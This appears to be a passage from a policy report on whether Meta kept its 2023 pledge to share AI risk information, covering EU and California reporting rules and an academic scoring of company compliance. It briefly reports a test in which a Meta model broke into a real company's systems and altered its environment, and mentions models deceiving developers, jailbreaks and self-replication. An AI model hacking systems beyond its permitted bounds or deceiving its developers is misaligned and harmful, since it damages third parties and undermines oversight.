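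A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act published in July 2025. If developers of the most capable models sign the code's safety chapter, they agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks and safeguards. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that built on them.

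A company is entitled to reject a voluntary code that asks for more than the law does, but Kaplan's objections don't fully explain why Meta rejected the safety chapter, which called for the kind of sharing Meta had pledged to work toward. xAI, which disliked other parts of the code, signed only the safety chapter. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code.

Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay. Constantin notes that the Act exempts providers of free and open models from some of the documentation that other providers must give the AI Office. That exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Meta could not avoid the incident rule for such a model by releasing its weights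 openly.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, also requires reports. Developers have 15 days to notify the state's emergency services office of a critical safety incident. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. The law shields these reports from public records requests, so the lack of a published report from Meta is not evidence that it hasn't filed one.

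Meta would probably not have had to report the hacking incident of August 2026 in California. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Irregular, the firm running the test, said the model had not broken out of the test environment. In Europe, Meta's duty to report would depend on the damage, since the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the internal environment of the company it breached. The pledge is broader than these laws, because a model that can break into a real company's systems has shown a dangerous capability even if nobody was hurt. Meta told the public about the incident, but it is unknown whether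 it also briefed any government.

### Do these laws replace the pledge?

Meta could argue that its 2023 commitments have ended because regulations on "substantially the same issues" have come into force. European and Californian officials now have a legal right to some of the information that companies pledged to share voluntarily, and the laws have deadlines and penalties that the pledge lacks.

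The two laws overlap too little with the pledge for that argument to succeed. Incident reports mostly concern harm that has already occurred, while the pledge also covers dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks that a company finds before anyone misuses them. Neither law requires Meta to warn Google or Anthropic about a flaw their models might share, so the pledge to share information with other companies has no legal replacement.

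There is also no federal equivalent. The June executive order is voluntary, and the September accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The pledge therefore still applies to Meta by its own terms.

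## How have outside assessors judged Meta's information sharing?

No official body checks whether Meta keeps the pledge, so academics, journalists and campaigners have tried to do so. The most thorough assessment gave Meta three points out of four for information sharing. Meta earned all three by belonging to organisations. The researchers cited no case in which Meta had passed a finding to another company or to a government.

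Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, published that assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in October 2025. They scored all 16 companies that had made the commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024.

### How the researchers scored the companies

The White House never specified what a company had to do to fulfil each commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, which they called indicators, each based on a passage of the official text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, giving a point if they found public documents showing that the company had done what the passage described.

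The assessors used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They thought this was fairer because each company controlled its own score by deciding what to disclose. They collected the main documents by hand, such as model cards, blog posts and safety policies, and then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. In their standard query, they asked what a company had done "since the beginning of 2023" that might fit the indicator. Meta could therefore get credit for something it had done months before the pledge.

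Two of the researchers scored every item separately and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, and all four researchers settled the rest together. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the items, because the companies received about half of the available points. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

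Where a commitment was vaguely worded, the researchers gave credit for constructive steps that met a minimum standard, even if a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. They were also generous in scoring information sharing.

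### How Meta got three points out of four

Four of the 30 indicators cover the information-sharing pledge. The full version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* includes the rule for each indicator and the reason for each of Meta's scores. The last column gives the published version's results for all 16 companies.

| Indicator | What a company had to show | Meta's score and the reason | Companies that passed |
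|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with companies | It shared non-public information about risks, capabilities or attempts to get round safeguards, mainly for safety and not through a commercial partnership | 1: Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), "which facilitates information-sharing among companies" | 9 (56.3%) |
| Sharing with government | It shared the same kind of information through a sustained channel and took the initiative in doing so | 0: Meta supplies services to the federal government but describes no channel for sharing information about its models | 2 (12.5%) |
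| A forum for standards | It founded or joined a body dedicated to standards and best practices for frontier AI safety | 1: Meta belongs to the AI Safety Institute Consortium and the FMF | 16 (100%) |
| A forum that shares risk information | Its forum handles sensitive information and restricts who can join and what members do with it | 1: the FMF "shares information as desired" | 7 (43.8%) |

Meta scored 75% on information sharing, the same as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got all four points, because they had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Meta was well above the average for the 16 companies, which together earned 34 of the 64 available points, or 53%. Across all eight commitments, Meta got 20 points out of 30, or 66.7%, tying it with Amazon for fifth place. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and the average was 53.3%.

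Seven companies pass the test for sharing with other companies in the full version, and nine pass in the published version. The full version is also inconsistent about Salesforce, which gets no point on this test in the summary of scores but gets one in the list of reasons, for belonging to a group called the AI Alliance. Meta's four scores are the same in the summary and the list, and its overall result is 66.7% in both versions.

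### What the 75% measures

Meta's point for sharing with companies has the weakest basis. The researchers' rule required a company to have shared non-public information, but the only reason they gave for Meta's point was that Meta belonged to a body that helps companies share information.

Wang and colleagues were stricter about sharing with governments. They gave no credit for membership of NIST's Consortium because they found no evidence that companies passed non-public information through it. If they had required the same evidence for the FMF, Meta would have lost its point for sharing with companies as well.

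The assessors had some reason to treat the two bodies differently, since the FMF's founders intended it for sharing information about risks, while NIST wanted the Consortium's help with guidance. The FMF's purpose is a reason to expect sharing, but it doesn't show that Meta told the other members anything.

The researchers gave seven companies the point for a forum that shares risk information. Six were the members of the FMF, including Meta, and the seventh was Stability AI, which got it for commitments on sharing information about child sexual abuse material. The researchers required restrictions on what members did with the information, but identified none at the FMF. The FMF's information-sharing agreement, which came after their cut-off date, includes such restrictions, so Meta's claim to the point is stronger now than it was at the end of 2024.

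Two of Meta's three points therefore came from a single decision to join the FMF in May 2024. A month earlier, Meta would have had only the point for the Consortium, or 25%, the same score the researchers gave Inflection, the one original signatory that is not in the FMF. By this method, joining tripled Meta's score, whether or not it ever shared anything with the other members.

### A stricter count

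It is easy to recalculate the score under a rule that gives credit for sharing only if there is public evidence that the company itself passed something on. The result depends on how far the rule extends. The mildest version applies it only to the two indicators on sharing with companies and with governments. A tougher version applies it to the risk-sharing forum as well, so that a company must have used the forum and not merely joined it. OpenAI is a useful comparison, because it got full marks in the original:

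| Rule | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers scored it | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| The company must have passed on information itself | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| The company must also have used the forum to do so | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Under the stricter rule, OpenAI would lose the same points as Meta, because its credit for sharing with companies was also based on its FMF membership. It would keep the point for sharing with government because of its testing agreement. Microsoft would lose as many points as Meta, because the researchers gave almost identical reasons for its scores. The rule would therefore lower all three companies' scores by the same amount and leave the gap between Meta and OpenAI unchanged.

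Under the strictest scoring rule, Meta keeps only one point, for joining a standards forum, which is the pledge's firm commitment. It scores zero on the other three indicators, the only ones that concern sharing risk information.

That zero is based on public evidence and may not reflect what Meta did. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company could keep its commitments without publishing proof. If Meta had privately warned Google in 2024, it would still have scored 75%, the same as if it had warned nobody. The method can't distinguish between these two cases, which matter most for this pledge.

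As a remedy, the researchers suggested that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, listing what they had done about each one. As a good example, they cited a web page where Anthropic had matched each of its commitments to its actions.

Evidence from after 2024 would change Meta's scores only slightly. The FMF's later accounts of members' exchanges do not name Meta as a source. Meta's private exchange of information about scams might regain the point for sharing with companies under the stricter rule, but only if fighting scams counts as advancing AI safety, which the researchers required to be the main purpose. The score for sharing with government would have stayed at zero until at least June 2026, when Meta was still hoping to sign a testing agreement.

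### What other assessors found

An earlier survey also found little evidence of information sharing. In July 2024, a year after the pledge, Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found signs of progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting.

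Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with Heikkilä's. This agreement carries some weight because the two assessments used different material. Heikkilä used brief answers to a journalist and comments from outside researchers, while Wang and colleagues went through hundreds of documents. But the companies were the main source for both, so neither assessment could have detected sharing that a company chose not to mention.

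A second review from around the first anniversary, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, gave no verdict on information sharing. It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed the companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to judge their compliance.

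Two of the article's criticisms of Meta nevertheless bear on what it could share. Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, although the White House list names self-replication as a capability to test for. A Meta spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that the company ran no specific test for it, but said that Meta did assess whether its models could carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be seen as a precursor. This partly answers the criticism, since a model that can't break into computers without help would be less able to spread to them. But Meta can't warn anyone about a capability it hasn't looked for. Wang and colleagues found the same gap in Meta's documents and withheld a point for it under red-teaming.

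The other criticism concerned Meta's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Stein-Perlman said that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important safety problems such as jailbreaks. People who found new ways round the safeguards on a Meta model would therefore have had less reason to tell the company, and Meta would have had fewer such findings to share. Wang and colleagues, however, gave Meta a point for its programme because it covered the company's large language models. Both judgments can be right, since a programme may pay for a software flaw that leaks users' data from a chatbot but not for a prompt that gets the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

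By the end of 2024, the companies had become reluctant to discuss the commitments. FedScoop, a news site that covers technology in the US government, reported before Trump returned to office that only a handful would comment publicly on whether they were keeping them.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies for written statements on their progress on the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord. Meta and 26 other companies had made the accord in Munich in February 2024, promising to combat deceptive AI content in elections. The ratings the Center published in February 2025 covered only the accord, not the information-sharing pledge.

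The Center's method would also have been a poor test of that pledge. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that its staff considered only the companies' replies and the web pages linked in them, assumed good faith, and did not check the claims against outside information. Wang and colleagues also relied on the companies' own material, but they at least rejected claims that didn't meet their rules. The Center's main article, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), called voluntary commitments no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight.

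The Center also published emails from the companies, some of which show how Meta's peers understood the information-sharing pledge. Amazon (2025) mentioned its membership in the FMF and its part in a federal cybersecurity agency's work on improving information sharing. Google went through the commitments one by one, and under this one it listed help for a government project that gives researchers access to AI resources, work on a shared safety benchmark, and a public competition to find harmful images that AI models could produce. Inflection cited a safety dataset it had released publicly, along with workshops and panel discussions. Palantir cited working groups and briefings it had given to members of Congress at policymakers' request.

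The briefings come closest to non-public sharing with a government, though Wang and colleagues' rule would probably exclude them because Palantir did not initiate them. None of the four companies described telling a competitor or an official about a particular jailbreak or dangerous capability. Meta was therefore not unusual in citing published material as evidence that it had kept the pledge.
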